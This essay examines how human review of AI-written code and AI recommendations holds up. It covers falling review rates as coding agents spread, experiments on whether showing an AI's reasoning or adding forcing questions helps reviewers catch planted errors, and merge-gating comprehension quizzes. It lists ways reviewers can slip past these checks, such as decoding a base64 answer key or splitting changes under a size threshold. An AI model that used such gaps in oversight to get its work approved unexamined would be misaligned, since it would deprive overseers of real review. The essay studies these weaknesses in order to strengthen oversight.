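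### Fewer comments on more code

Many software projects publish their review records, so researchers can follow them over several years. A programmer proposes a code change in a *pull request*, and colleagues can comment on particular lines and approve it before someone merges it into the project.

Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 2,135 open-source repositories (project folders) belonging to 224 organisations that do AI research and development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before programmers commonly used coding agents, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests. A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

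They separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. They call these accounts "fleet operators", meaning accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, but identified them by volume alone. They sorted the remaining pull requests by whether the code contained traces of an AI tool.

| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
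|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | None found | 71% | None found | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

The first row probably includes some AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace. The comment figures cover only pull requests that a person had reviewed. The comment figures for the high-volume accounts are fragile, because only 3–7% of those accounts' pull requests had any comment on a line of code. The steep fall in these accounts' review rate depends on which projects are in the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44% of the accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

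Over the whole study period, the review rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points below the rate for the others. This gap disappears if repositories count according to their number of core contributors instead of their number of pull requests. An invented example shows how that can happen:

- Project A has 10 core contributors. People review 80% of its 900 ordinary changes and 80% of its 100 AI-assisted changes.
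- Project B has 2 core contributors. People review 50% of its 100 ordinary changes and 50% of its 300 AI-assisted changes.

Neither project treats AI-assisted code differently. But if every change counts equally, the review rate is 77% for ordinary changes and 57.5% for AI-assisted ones, because most of the AI-assisted changes come from the project that reviews less. If each project is weighted by its number of contributors, both rates are 75%. The 8-point gap in the real data may have a more complicated explanation, but it is not good evidence that reviewers pay less attention to a change because AI wrote it.

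The fall in comments per 1,000 lines is harder to dismiss, since it appears in every type of pull request and in the constant set of repositories, but it is partly due to larger changes. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while comments per pull request fell from about 1.45 to 1.1. That is a drop of roughly a quarter, and larger changes account for the rest of the fall in comments per 1,000 lines. Reviewed pull requests with detected AI use also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026, spread over about 770 lines. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody would comment on line by line. Reviewers may well be reading each line less carefully, but the ratio would also fall if they gave every change about the same attention and the changes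 got longer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized software company's internal records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

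The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed near 50%, so nearly all of the decline was in reviews that left some evidence of engagement. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and roughly doubled the number of approvals without a comment.

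A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to mention, and the company's cruder measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss many defects and that the share of reversals is diluted as the number of pull requests grows. The data also come from a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

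Human review of agent-written code may be becoming more common in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50% of merged, agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14%. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

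Automated comments can distort the counts too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments, so anyone who included the bots' comments would have badly overestimated how much people were reviewing.

### When the record becomes a target

The company's goal was a natural test of Goodhart's law, since engineers could have doubled their pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. He and his colleagues found little sign of that. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and output rose when an individual engineer began to use AI tools but changed little when the company announced the goal. So people do not always game a target. But the official measure counted merged changes and did not include how much less people were reviewing them.

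Reviewers can easily meet targets for review activity without doing the review. If the insurer requires five minutes on every justification, the claims officer can leave the page open without reading it. She can also scroll to the bottom if the rules require that, or type "reviewed, no concerns" if they require a comment. She needn't be lazy or dishonest to do this. She can't give 300 files five minutes each in an eight-hour day, so she may open several at once and let their timers run together.

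Override quotas can do direct harm. If an insurer expects a reviewer to override 5% of recommendations and the system is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewer has to overturn at least 30 correct recommendations in every 1,000 to meet that rate.

A speed target discourages careful review. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to open patient files would presumably have looked slow on it.

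A minimum reading time also removes information the insurer already had. Before the rule, a 20-second approval of a 1,200-word justification showed that the officer had not read it in full. Under the rule, every approval takes at least five minutes, so the insurer can no longer tell from the log whether an officer read the justification or just waited.

### Choosing which approvals to examine

Activity records can still help an organisation decide where to check comprehension. Bodkin and colleagues intend their review measures as prompts for the auditors who would examine a team orally. They warn that a change in the measures does not prove poor comprehension, and that st
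able measures are not evidence of good comprehension.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional research team whose process looks healthy. Colleagues have reviewed every change, the automated tests pass, and reviews take a normal amount of time. The auditors select the team because its volume of merged code has tripled while comments per line have fallen. When they question the team's leader, he says the program leaves unfinished test runs out of its ranking. In fact, it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. The example shows how the measures are supposed to prompt an examination, but since the team is invented, it is not evidence that falling comment rates reveal such gaps in understanding. To test this, Bodkin and colleagues suggest comparing their measures with the results of actual examinations.

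The insurer could do the same with its claims officers. It might select approvals made too quickly for a full reading, approvals where the officer never opened the patient's file, and the work of officers whose override rates differ sharply from their colleagues' on similar cases. A senior officer would then decide each case again or ask the first officer to explain it.

Some of the cases should be chosen at random. Otherwise an officer who always waits six minutes will never be examined, and the insurer cannot learn whether its warning signs work. Suppose the senior officer examines 100 flagged approvals and 100 random ones, and finds missed errors in 20 of the flagged cases and 4 of the random ones. Fast approvals and unopened files would then be worth following up. If she finds about the same number in each group, the insurer should look for better signs. In either case, it should keep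 the flags out of performance reviews, because its best officer may have made some of the 20-second approvals.

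## Do reviewers catch more errors when they see the reasoning or must answer questions about it?

An activity log can show that a claims officer never opened a letter, but it cannot make her open it. To help reviewers find more errors, an organisation can show them the AI system's reasoning next to its answer, or lock the "Approve" button until they have answered a question about that reasoning. Researchers have tested both. People who read the reasoning still miss many faults in it, and they are worst at noticing what it leaves out. Some questions may help, but a detailed experiment gives conflicting results on whether they work better than no questions.

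### Six ways to present the same solution

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of an AI system's reasoning affects how well people find mistakes in it. They had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, logic and factual questions, each in six formats. To keep answer quality equal, they used only the 27 of 140 questions that the model answered correctly in every format. They then planted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions.

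Fifty volunteers from university classes took part. For the error-finding task, each judged one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to pick the faulty step or answer that there was none.

| Format | What the reader sees | Favourite of | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The answer, with no reasoning requested | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
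| Step by step | A plain sequence of steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority vote | One of several attempts, with a score for how far they agreed | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first | A plan, then the work that follows it | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Subproblems | Smaller questions, solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template | A general method, then its use on this problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

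Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check better with plain steps. The plan-first format fits that conclusion well, since it won the most votes but people found its faulty step only 57.1% of the time. The subproblem format fits less well, because people liked it and also found 90.5% of its errors. The vote for favourite was also close, with 13 of 50 people choosing plan-first and 11 each choosing the step-by-step and subproblem formats.

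The false-alarm rates are based on very few answers. Each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between sound and faulty solutions, so 20.8% must be 5 false alarms in 24 sound solutions, and 7.7% must be one or two false alarms. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is less likely to be due to chance, although the results section gives no significance test for it. The section also gives no separate rate for people who noticed that something was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

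Differences between the formats are also partly differences between tasks, because the factual questions had planted errors in only two formats, subproblems and template. The method is also poorly suited to the direct-answer format, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires steps in which a reader can locate an error. The 60% in the first row is therefore a poor measure of how well people do when they see no reasoning.

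In another part of the study, Lim and colleagues asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement between participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An employer who asks reviewers "which step does this approval depend on?" would probably get different answers even if they had all read the same text.

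### What the reasoning leaves out

Lim and colleagues planted errors that a reader could see on the page. The denial of the spinal injection has a fault that a reader can't see on the page, because none of its five steps mentions the second clinic.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested omissions directly. They paid 800 online workers to read one AI explanation each, given with a verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a critical premise or step, added a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones.

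| Explanation | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of the people who read an explanation with a missing step reported no error. Some of the others may have been guessing, since 15.5% of participants reported an error in a sound explanation. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common fault in explanations they had not altered. They also gave the same task to AI models, which caught contradictions and invented content well but omissions much less reliably. A second AI system might therefore not catch the omissions that human reviewers miss.

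The explanation's tone also mattered. When it included phrases such as "it is evident that", the odds that a participant would report an error fell by nearly 40%, but agreement and trust stayed about the same. An insurer would therefore not detect this effect by surveying its officers about their trust in the system.

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), and so were people who trusted the system (−0.45). Park and colleagues infer from this that people examine the reasoning less when they agree with the answer. That is plausible, since an officer who already expects a denial has little reason to look for a second clinic. But participants reported errors before they rated their agreement, so finding an error may also have lowered their opinion of the verdict.

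Suppose an officer at the insurer sees 300 recommendations, 6 of them wrong because the reasoning omits a fact, and performs as Park's participants did. She would catch 2 of the 6 and raise about 46 false alarms on the other 294. Only roughly 1 in 20 of her alarms would be right, so she might reasonably conclude that her suspicions were a waste of time.

### Reading an agent's log

An AI agent doing a task on the web produces a record longer than five steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each on Magentic-UI, a system that controls a web browser and lists its plan, its actions and its reasons for them.

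In the first study, employees of a large technology company supervised three errands at once. Errors occurred in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart held only two. Checking the cart would have helped more than reading the log more closely.

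The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work by asking people whether the agent's answer was correct. A flowchart, which concentrated on the process, had the lowest error-finding rate, and people liked it least. A summary organised around the task's specification had the highest rate, and people liked it most. The preferred format was therefore also the effective one, unlike the plan-first format in Lim's study. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake with the five-step denial.

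The third study tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old interface were (0.85). The study had only twelve participants, too few for precise estimates. If the pattern held in a larger group, reviewers using the new interface would approve work faster and more confidently, but their approvals would be wrong about as often as before.

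The interface showed participants the agent's assumptions, whereas a forcing function would have required them to work out the assumptions themselves.

### Making people stop before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions make a reviewer think before going on. The idea is older than AI. Medicine and aviation used it in checklists, in "diagnostic time-outs" and in the rule that a doctor must name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Explanations don't reliably make reviewers think in this way. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, and trusted it more.

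*To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), is the experiment that most later work on AI builds on. It tested three forcing designs with 199 participants. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only if they asked for it, and a third made them wait for it.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with interfaces that showed only the suggestion and an explanation. The designs that reduced it most got the worst ratings, and Ghosh and colleagues report that users often found them frustrating, complex or cumbersome. If an insurer let its officers vote on their screen design, they might therefore reject the version that worked best.

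Buçinca and her colleagues studied single suggestions, but reviewers now often have to judge a plan of several steps and a long draft based on it. A half-minute delay gives a reviewer time to read such a plan but doesn't help her decide what to check.

### Questions about a plan

Ghosh and colleagues, a team from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Microsoft Research, tested questions about the plan itself. In July and August 2025 they paid 214 online participants in Britain and the United States to review five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Each piece came with the plan that the model had followed. The participants fell into four groups:

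- *None* (60 people) answered no questions about the plan and clicked "Proceed".
- *Assumptions* (45 people) opened at least one step of the plan and said what assumptions lay behind it. They could choose from two suggested answers, tick both, or write their own.
- *WhatIf* (50 people) picked the most critical step of the plan and described in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. "No impact" was an acceptable answer.
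- *Both* (59 people) answered the Assumptions questions and then the WhatIf questions.

In the denial example, an Assumptions question about step 3 would ask what the officer must take for granted if the file shows four weeks of physiotherapy. One good answer is that the patient attended only one clinic, which she can check. A WhatIf question would ask what happens if step 3 is wrong. She could correctly answer that the patient might then qualify for the injection, without opening the file. The WhatIf question here tests whether she knows what the denial depends on, while the Assumptions question is more likely to lead her to the missing letter.

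The researchers planted errors in three of the five plans, and the drafts followed the plans, errors included.

| Task | Fault in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a library notice (warm-up) | None |
| Report on user reviews of an app | A step that emphasises the positive reviews, although many are negative |
| Write an essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summarise a city council meeting for the mayor | No step for the follow-up actions that the task asked for |
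| Summarise new research on Anne Frank's death for museum executives | Two unnecessary steps, including one on her resilience and the importance of her diary |

For each task, participants saw the plan and the draft and rated how close the work was to ready. They then answered their group's questions, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers compared the feedback with the list of planted errors. Accepting a faulty draft was overreliance on the AI, and rejecting a sound one was underreliance.

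Two design choices affect how to interpret the results. First, the None group was under much more pressure to review than an officer with an "Approve" button. Its members rated every draft twice, wrote comments, and knew good feedback could earn a bonus. Even if the questions made little difference compared with this group, they might still make a difference compared with just clicking "Approve". Second, some of the faults were matters of editorial judgement. A participant who thought a museum's executives would welcome a closing line about the diary could count as overreliant, but I suspect many sensible editors would have left the line in.

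### What the questions changed

Overreliance was lowest in the Assumptions group and highest in the WhatIf group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). No other pair of groups differed significantly, including Assumptions and None. Overall accuracy followed the same pattern, with the Assumptions group most accurate but significantly better only than the WhatIf group (p = 0.04).

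Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Assumptions questions "most effectively reduced overreliance". The comparison with WhatIf doesn't establish this, because the Assumptions questions may have helped people, the WhatIf questions may have distracted them, or both. Only a comparison with the None group could show which, and neither the Assumptions group nor the WhatIf group differed reliably from it.

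The effect is moderate. The published statistics imply that the two groups' rates of overreliance differed by at most about 19 percentage points. The test also seems to have treated every answer as independent, since the reported effect size matches a sample of 285 answers, and the 95 people in the two groups each reviewed three faulty drafts. But someone who misses one error is probably more likely to miss the next, so these answers contain less information than answers from 285 different people would, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.008 suggests.

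People asked about assumptions (the Assumptions group) also revised their ratings of the drafts significantly more than the None group did. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for individual participants and their attitudes. A changed rating is also a weak sign of careful review, since a person can change a correct judgement into a wrong one.

### An odds ratio that points the other way

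The paper's appendix contains a second analysis of accuracy, with results opposite to those of the first. The second should be the better test because its statistical model accounts for repeated answers from the same person, differences between tasks, and participants' thinking styles and experience with AI.

| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Odds ratio compared with None |
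|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 0.45 |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 0.67 |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 1 (the reference) |
| WhatIf | 4th | 58% | 1.24 |

The odds of an accurate answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They were 52/48, or about 1.08, for the None group and 33/67, or about 0.49, for the Assumptions group. Dividing the second by the first gives the odds ratio of 0.45. Taken literally, this ratio means that the Assumptions questions more than halved the odds that a participant would judge a draft correctly.

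An adjustment can change a ranking, but a complete reversal is surprising here because the researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, and the groups did not differ significantly in thinking style, AI use or trust. The ranking of the tasks also reversed, with people less accurate on the drafts with planted errors in the unadjusted figures but more accurate on them in the model.

The paper's text does not resolve the conflict between the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. It describes them as consistent, which they are not. The appendix states that the Assumptions group had the lowest accuracy, but also that the Assumptions questions made incorrect judgements less likely.

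A coding error would explain all of this, but it is only a guess, because the paper defines 1 as a correct judgement. If the data file instead used 1 for a wrong judgement and 0 for a right one, the "accuracy" column would show error rates. The Assumptions group would then have been right 67% of the time and the None group 48%, and the odds ratio of 0.45 would be the paper's best evidence that the questions work.

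The comparison between Assumptions and None has a further inconsistency. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.002 for the odds ratio, but 0.33 for the same two groups after a correction for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six pairs, so even a strict correction would only multiply 0.002 by six, to 0.012. It is therefore unclear which group did better and whether the difference is significant.

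In the model, accuracy did depend on the group (p = 0.0006). For reviewing plans of this kind, the unadjusted results favour a question about assumptions over a what-if question, but they don't establish that either is better than asking the reviewer only for written feedback. Ghosh and colleagues could settle the direction of the adjusted result by checking how they coded the outcome.

### Help from the answer options

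If the Assumptions questions worked, it may have been because some of the suggested answers, which GPT-4o wrote, hinted at the planted error. That benefit would not carry over to live review. For the step that emphasised positive reviews, one option was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive. In the council task, where the plan had left out the follow-up actions, an option for the last step read "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." Reviewers who remembered that the task had asked for action items would have had good reason to pause at that option.

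The WhatIf questions used the same template for every task and offered no such hints. The experiment therefore varied both the kind of thinking and the amount of help.

The insurer's software would have to write the options without any information about which step was wrong. If it missed the second clinic when it drafted the denial, it might well miss it again when it listed the assumptions. The officer would then choose between two harmless statements and approve the denial. A blank box wouldn't mislead her, but she would have to think of the second clinic herself.

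Participants had to answer questions about only one step of the plan, and they could pick the easiest. On average they opened more than one, which suggests that many took the exercise seriously. But the questions had no right or wrong answers, so a careless response opened the next screen just as a careful one did. An employer would have to decide what counts as a good answer before using the responses as proof of comprehension.

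The researchers also watched 12 other people work through some of the tasks with each type of question. Five had concentrated on the draft before the questions appeared, and three had used the plan only for reference. The questions prompted people to return to steps they had skipped and source material they had barely read. One participant, unsure where to start, noticed through an Assumptions question that the plan relied on information missing from the source. A forcing function should produce this behaviour, but the participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, so they were unlikely to click through without reading.

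### Do people dislike the checks that work?

Buçinca and her colleagues found a clear conflict between what people liked and what helped them, but later studies make this look less like a general rule. In the Microsoft comparison of three summaries, people found errors at the highest rate with the most popular design. In Lim's study, one popular format worked badly for locating errors and another worked well.

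Ghosh and colleagues report in their abstract that users found the WhatIf questions more helpful than the Assumptions questions, even though the Assumptions questions worked better. But in their detailed results, the helpfulness ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The Both group gave its questions the highest helpfulness ratings but showed no significant gain in accuracy or reduction in overreliance. In the interviews, six people liked Assumptions best and four liked WhatIf best.

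Overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, though people found the Assumptions questions less demanding than the combined set. One interviewee called the WhatIf questions "more mental work than I expected".

A check can therefore be both effective and tolerable. But reviewers' opinions are a poor way to identify such a check, because people can rate a tool as helpful even if it doesn't change their error rate. An employer choosing between two designs needs to count the errors reviewers miss with each.

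### From paid participants to professional reviewers

Most of these participants were students or paid online workers, and few of the tasks required specialist knowledge. Professionals should have an advantage, particularly in spotting omissions, because they know what ought to be there. For example, a claims officer knows that patients change clinics, which might never occur to an online worker reading the same file. Familiarity with the technology seems less useful, since the employees in the first Microsoft study were used to AI agents and still ended up with many wrong results.

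Other differences probably made errors easier to catch in the experiments than at work. Three of the five drafts in Ghosh's study contained an error, as did three of the four kinds of explanation in Park's. Park's study also asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. At work, a reviewer may see dozens of correct outputs in a row, and nobody asks her that question. Since people catch fewer failures when a system is usually reliable, these experiments may well overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work.

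Repetition is another problem. Ghosh's participants saw the questions five times in about an hour. An officer who handled 300 files a day would see them 300 times, which would take two and a half hours at 30 seconds per file. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether the effect of a question wears off as the answers become routine.

Comparisons between designs may carry over better than the detection rates do, but they also depend on the kind of work being reviewed. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that questions about assumptions suit writing, where a fluent draft can still frame the task wrongly. They expect what-if questions to be more useful in the later stages of programming or data analysis, when the reviewer is looking for unusual cases and ways the result could fail. For example, a programmer asked what happens if a payment service stops responding may find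 a bug that questions about the plan's assumptions would not reveal.

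## How do quizzes and written explanations test a reviewer's understanding?

Ghosh's participants could give almost any answer and move on because their questions had no answer key. A quiz has correct answers, and a reviewer who fails it can't approve the work. Programmers have built several such tools for code written by AI agents. The tools are cheap and easy to install, but their makers don't report testing whether they stop people who don't understand the code. Better evidence about such questions comes from research on programming students and from a randomised experiment with programmers.

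### Quizzes that block a code change

GitHub, a website where software teams store and review code, can run a small program whenever something happens to a pull request. PR Quiz, a 2025 tool, uses this feature to question the reviewer. According to dkamm, in *PR Quiz*, it works like this:

1. A reviewer approves a pull request.
2. If the change is at least 100 lines long, the tool sends it to an OpenAI model, which writes multiple-choice questions about it.
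3. The tool puts the quiz on a temporary web page.
4. The reviewer has ten minutes and three attempts to pass, and the tool blocks the code until she does.

These numbers are defaults, and a team can change them or allow unlimited attempts.

Commit Comprehension Gate instead quizzes the developer who wrote the change. IslandBytes describes the tool in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*. Anthropic's model Claude writes three multiple-choice questions, and the tool posts them as a comment on the pull request. The developer must answer all three correctly before the merge but can retry as often as necessary. The tool ignores answers from anyone else, and if the developer changes the code, Claude writes new questions.

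PR Guard also asks the author three questions, but the author answers in free text. An AI model reads the answers and decides whether the author understands the change (Mohammad, 2025). If it decides that they don't, the tool posts the model's reasons.

A developer who has an AI agent write code is also a reviewer of that code. If a team quizzes only the colleague who later approves the change, it won't learn whether the developer read it.

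In *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (2026), Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, describes a rule he sets for himself. He asks his AI agent for an illustrated explanation of each change, with a five-question quiz at the end. He doesn't send code to colleagues until he can pass the quiz, and he does the same when he reviews theirs. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because an agent can easily work faster than he can follow. He expects agents to get better at checking their own work, so his main reason for understanding the code is to be able to think of what to build next.

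| | Who answers | Questions | Attempts | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR Quiz | The reviewer, after approving | Multiple choice | 3 by default | Software, using the AI's answer key |
| Commit Comprehension Gate | The author | 3 multiple choice, all of which must be right | Unlimited | Software, using the AI's answer key |
| PR Guard | The author | 3 written answers | No stated limit | An AI model |
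| Litt's rule | Litt, as author or reviewer | 5 multiple choice | No stated limit | The quiz page, using the AI's answer key |

Each tool has an obvious weakness. Commit Comprehension Gate stores its answer key in a hidden part of the comment that contains the questions. IslandBytes did this to avoid running a database. The key is in base64, which anyone can decode with a free tool, and the sample in the post begins with characters that decode to `{"questions": [`. An author who fails PR Guard's check gets feedback on what his answer was missing. With PR Quiz, a programmer can avoid the quiz by splitting a 240-line change into three 80-line changes. When dkamm announced the tool on a programmers' forum in *Show HN*, one reader proposed submitting a change that deletes it. Another replied that a team can require human review for any change to the files that run such tools.

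These holes matter less to Litt, who would only be cheating himself.

None of the four has a reported evaluation. dkamm found that reasoning models wrote better questions, but describes the testing as limited. Mohammad leaves trials on large codebases to future work and acknowledges that an author could have an AI write the answers.

### What a lucky guess achieves

A reviewer who knows nothing about the change has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing the right answer to a question with four equally plausible options. If she must answer all three questions correctly to pass a quiz, her chance of passing by luck is (1/4)³, or 1.6%. If she gets three attempts with new questions each time, her chance of passing at least once is 1 − (63/64)³, or 4.6%.

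This assumes that all four options look plausible to her. If she can rule out two options in every question from the output alone, her chance of passing without reading the reasoning rises to (1/2)³, or 12.5%, in one attempt and to 33% in three.

Adding questions reduces lucky passes, but it also makes the quiz harder to pass for people who did the work. The last column of the table shows how often a competent reviewer passes on the first attempt if she has an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly.

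| Pass mark | Guessing among four options: one attempt | Three attempts | Guessing between two options: one attempt | Three attempts | Competent reviewer, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 12.5% | 33% | 73% |
| 5 out of 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 9.1% | 59% |
| 4 out of 5 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 18.8% | 46% | 92% |

When a quiz's wrong answers are plausible, four out of five is a better pass mark than three out of three, because it stops guessers equally well and fails far fewer competent reviewers. But when the wrong answers are easy to rule out, four out of five lets more guessers through than three out of three. An organisation therefore needs to know how plausible its wrong answers are before it chooses a pass mark.

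Retries with the same questions are a bigger problem. Commit Comprehension Gate calls the AI only once for each version of the code, so the questions stay the same until the author changes the code. If each of the three questions has four options, there are 64 possible sets of answers, and an author who tries them all will eventually pass. If the tool also showed which answers were wrong, the author would need at most four attempts.

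AI-written options can be easier to guess than the table assumes. Litt published his quiz prompt online in *Explain Diff* (as geoffreylitt), and one user commented that the correct answer was always the longest, so he could answer without reading the question. Another user noticed that the correct answer was usually the second option. A reader who spots a reliable pattern can pass every time, however many questions there are.

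A third user posted a longer version of the prompt with rules to prevent this. Under these rules, the AI must shuffle the options, keep them similar in length and detail, and base each wrong answer on a real misunderstanding of the change. The rules are sensible, but nobody in the discussion reported counting how many people could still guess the answers. Ordinary software can do the shuffling, and one user moved it into a script instead of relying on the AI to vary the order.

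### When the answer key is wrong

Readers of the PR Quiz announcement asked what happens if the AI gets an answer wrong. The denial of the spinal injection shows how serious such an error can be. Suppose the insurer's software displays the question "How many weeks of physiotherapy has the patient completed?" and takes its answer key, "four", from the reasoning behind the denial. An officer who copies the number from step 3 passes. An officer who finds the second clinic's letter in the file and answers "seven" fails, even though only she reviewed the case properly.

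The insurer can avoid part of this problem by asking about the reasoning instead of the facts, for example "How many weeks does step 3 count?" The officer who found the letter can answer correctly and still reject the denial. She also needs a way to report that the reasoning or the answer key is wrong. Such a report should stop the approval and go to a senior colleague, because it may be the quiz's most useful result.

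When reviewers are quizzed on code, software can take some of the answers from the program itself. Researchers in programming education generate questions by analysing a student's code, so the correct answer does not depend on an AI's opinion. On the blog of the software company Mergify, an engineer describes a daily quiz that draws on the company's test suite, a set of automated checks on how the program behaves. He got 3 out of 10 on his first quiz about a system whose code he changed almost every day. This is one man's score on a quiz he built himself, but it illustrates how little approving code can teach a person about it. An insurer has no equivalent way to take answers from a patient's file, so people will need to check its answer keys more.

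### Questions that need the reasoning

A question can test the wrong thing even if its answer key is correct and its options are well shuffled. Suppose the claims officer sees this output: "Deny the spinal injection. The patient has not met the physiotherapy requirement." The five steps of reasoning are in the folded panel. Four kinds of question about these steps would each test something different.

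| Kind of question | Example | Good answer | Can she answer from the output alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which requirement has the patient not met? | Physiotherapy | Yes |
| Dependency | What must be true of the patient's records for step 3 to be right? | They include every physiotherapy session | Partly, because any denial for lack of treatment depends on complete records |
| Counterfactual | If step 3 counted one more week, would the denial still follow? | Yes, because five weeks is still less than six | No, but she can guess yes or no |
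| Weakest step | Which step would you check first, and against what? | Step 3, against the records of every clinic | No |

The recall question doesn't test understanding here, because the output contains the answer. "How many weeks does step 3 count?" is only slightly better, because the officer has to open the panel to answer it but can copy the number without knowing why it matters.

The answer to the counterfactual question is harder to copy because it isn't on the screen. The reviewer has to find the four weeks in step 3 and the six weeks in step 2 and compare them. Asking about one extra week is better than asking about three, because one week wouldn't change the decision and people may assume that any change mentioned in a quiz does. A good quiz would use both kinds of change, so that "the decision would be different" isn't always right. It could also ask her to choose the reason, so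 that a yes-or-no guess is less likely to succeed.

Dependency questions need plausible wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is "the records include every session." If the wrong answers are the doctor's name and the patient's address, a reviewer can guess the right one from the word "physiotherapy" in the output. "The same therapist gave every session" is a better wrong answer because it also concerns the physiotherapy, and someone who hadn't read the policy might believe it.

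The weakest-step question is the only one of the four that clearly directs the officer to the file, but it is also the hardest to mark. An officer could reasonably choose step 4, the claim that none of the policy's exceptions applies, because it lists none of them. Lim's participants agreed little about which step led most directly to an answer, so an answer key that accepts only "step 3" would mark some careful reviewers wrong. The insurer should accept any step for which the officer names a real doubt and a document that could settle it.

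None of this guarantees that she will find the missing letter, because she could answer the first three questions perfectly by considering only the five steps.

### Testing the questions on people who saw only the output

The last column of that table contains judgements, which an organisation can check by comparing how people answer the questions when they have seen only the output with how others answer when they have also read the reasoning. Designers of reading tests face the same problem, because a question about a passage doesn't test reading if people can answer it without the passage.

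Suppose 40 people who saw only the output answer a question with four options. If they are guessing, about 10 should get it right, and 16 or more would do so only about 3% of the time. If 30 answer correctly, the output or the wording reveals the answer, and the insurer should rewrite the question. The insurer should also compare their scores with those of the group that read the reasoning. If that group does no better, the question may be confusing, or its key may be wrong.

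The people in the first group should know the work, because a claims officer can rule out more wrong answers than someone outside the company can. If the insurer tested its questions on the public, it would underestimate how often its own staff could pass without reading.

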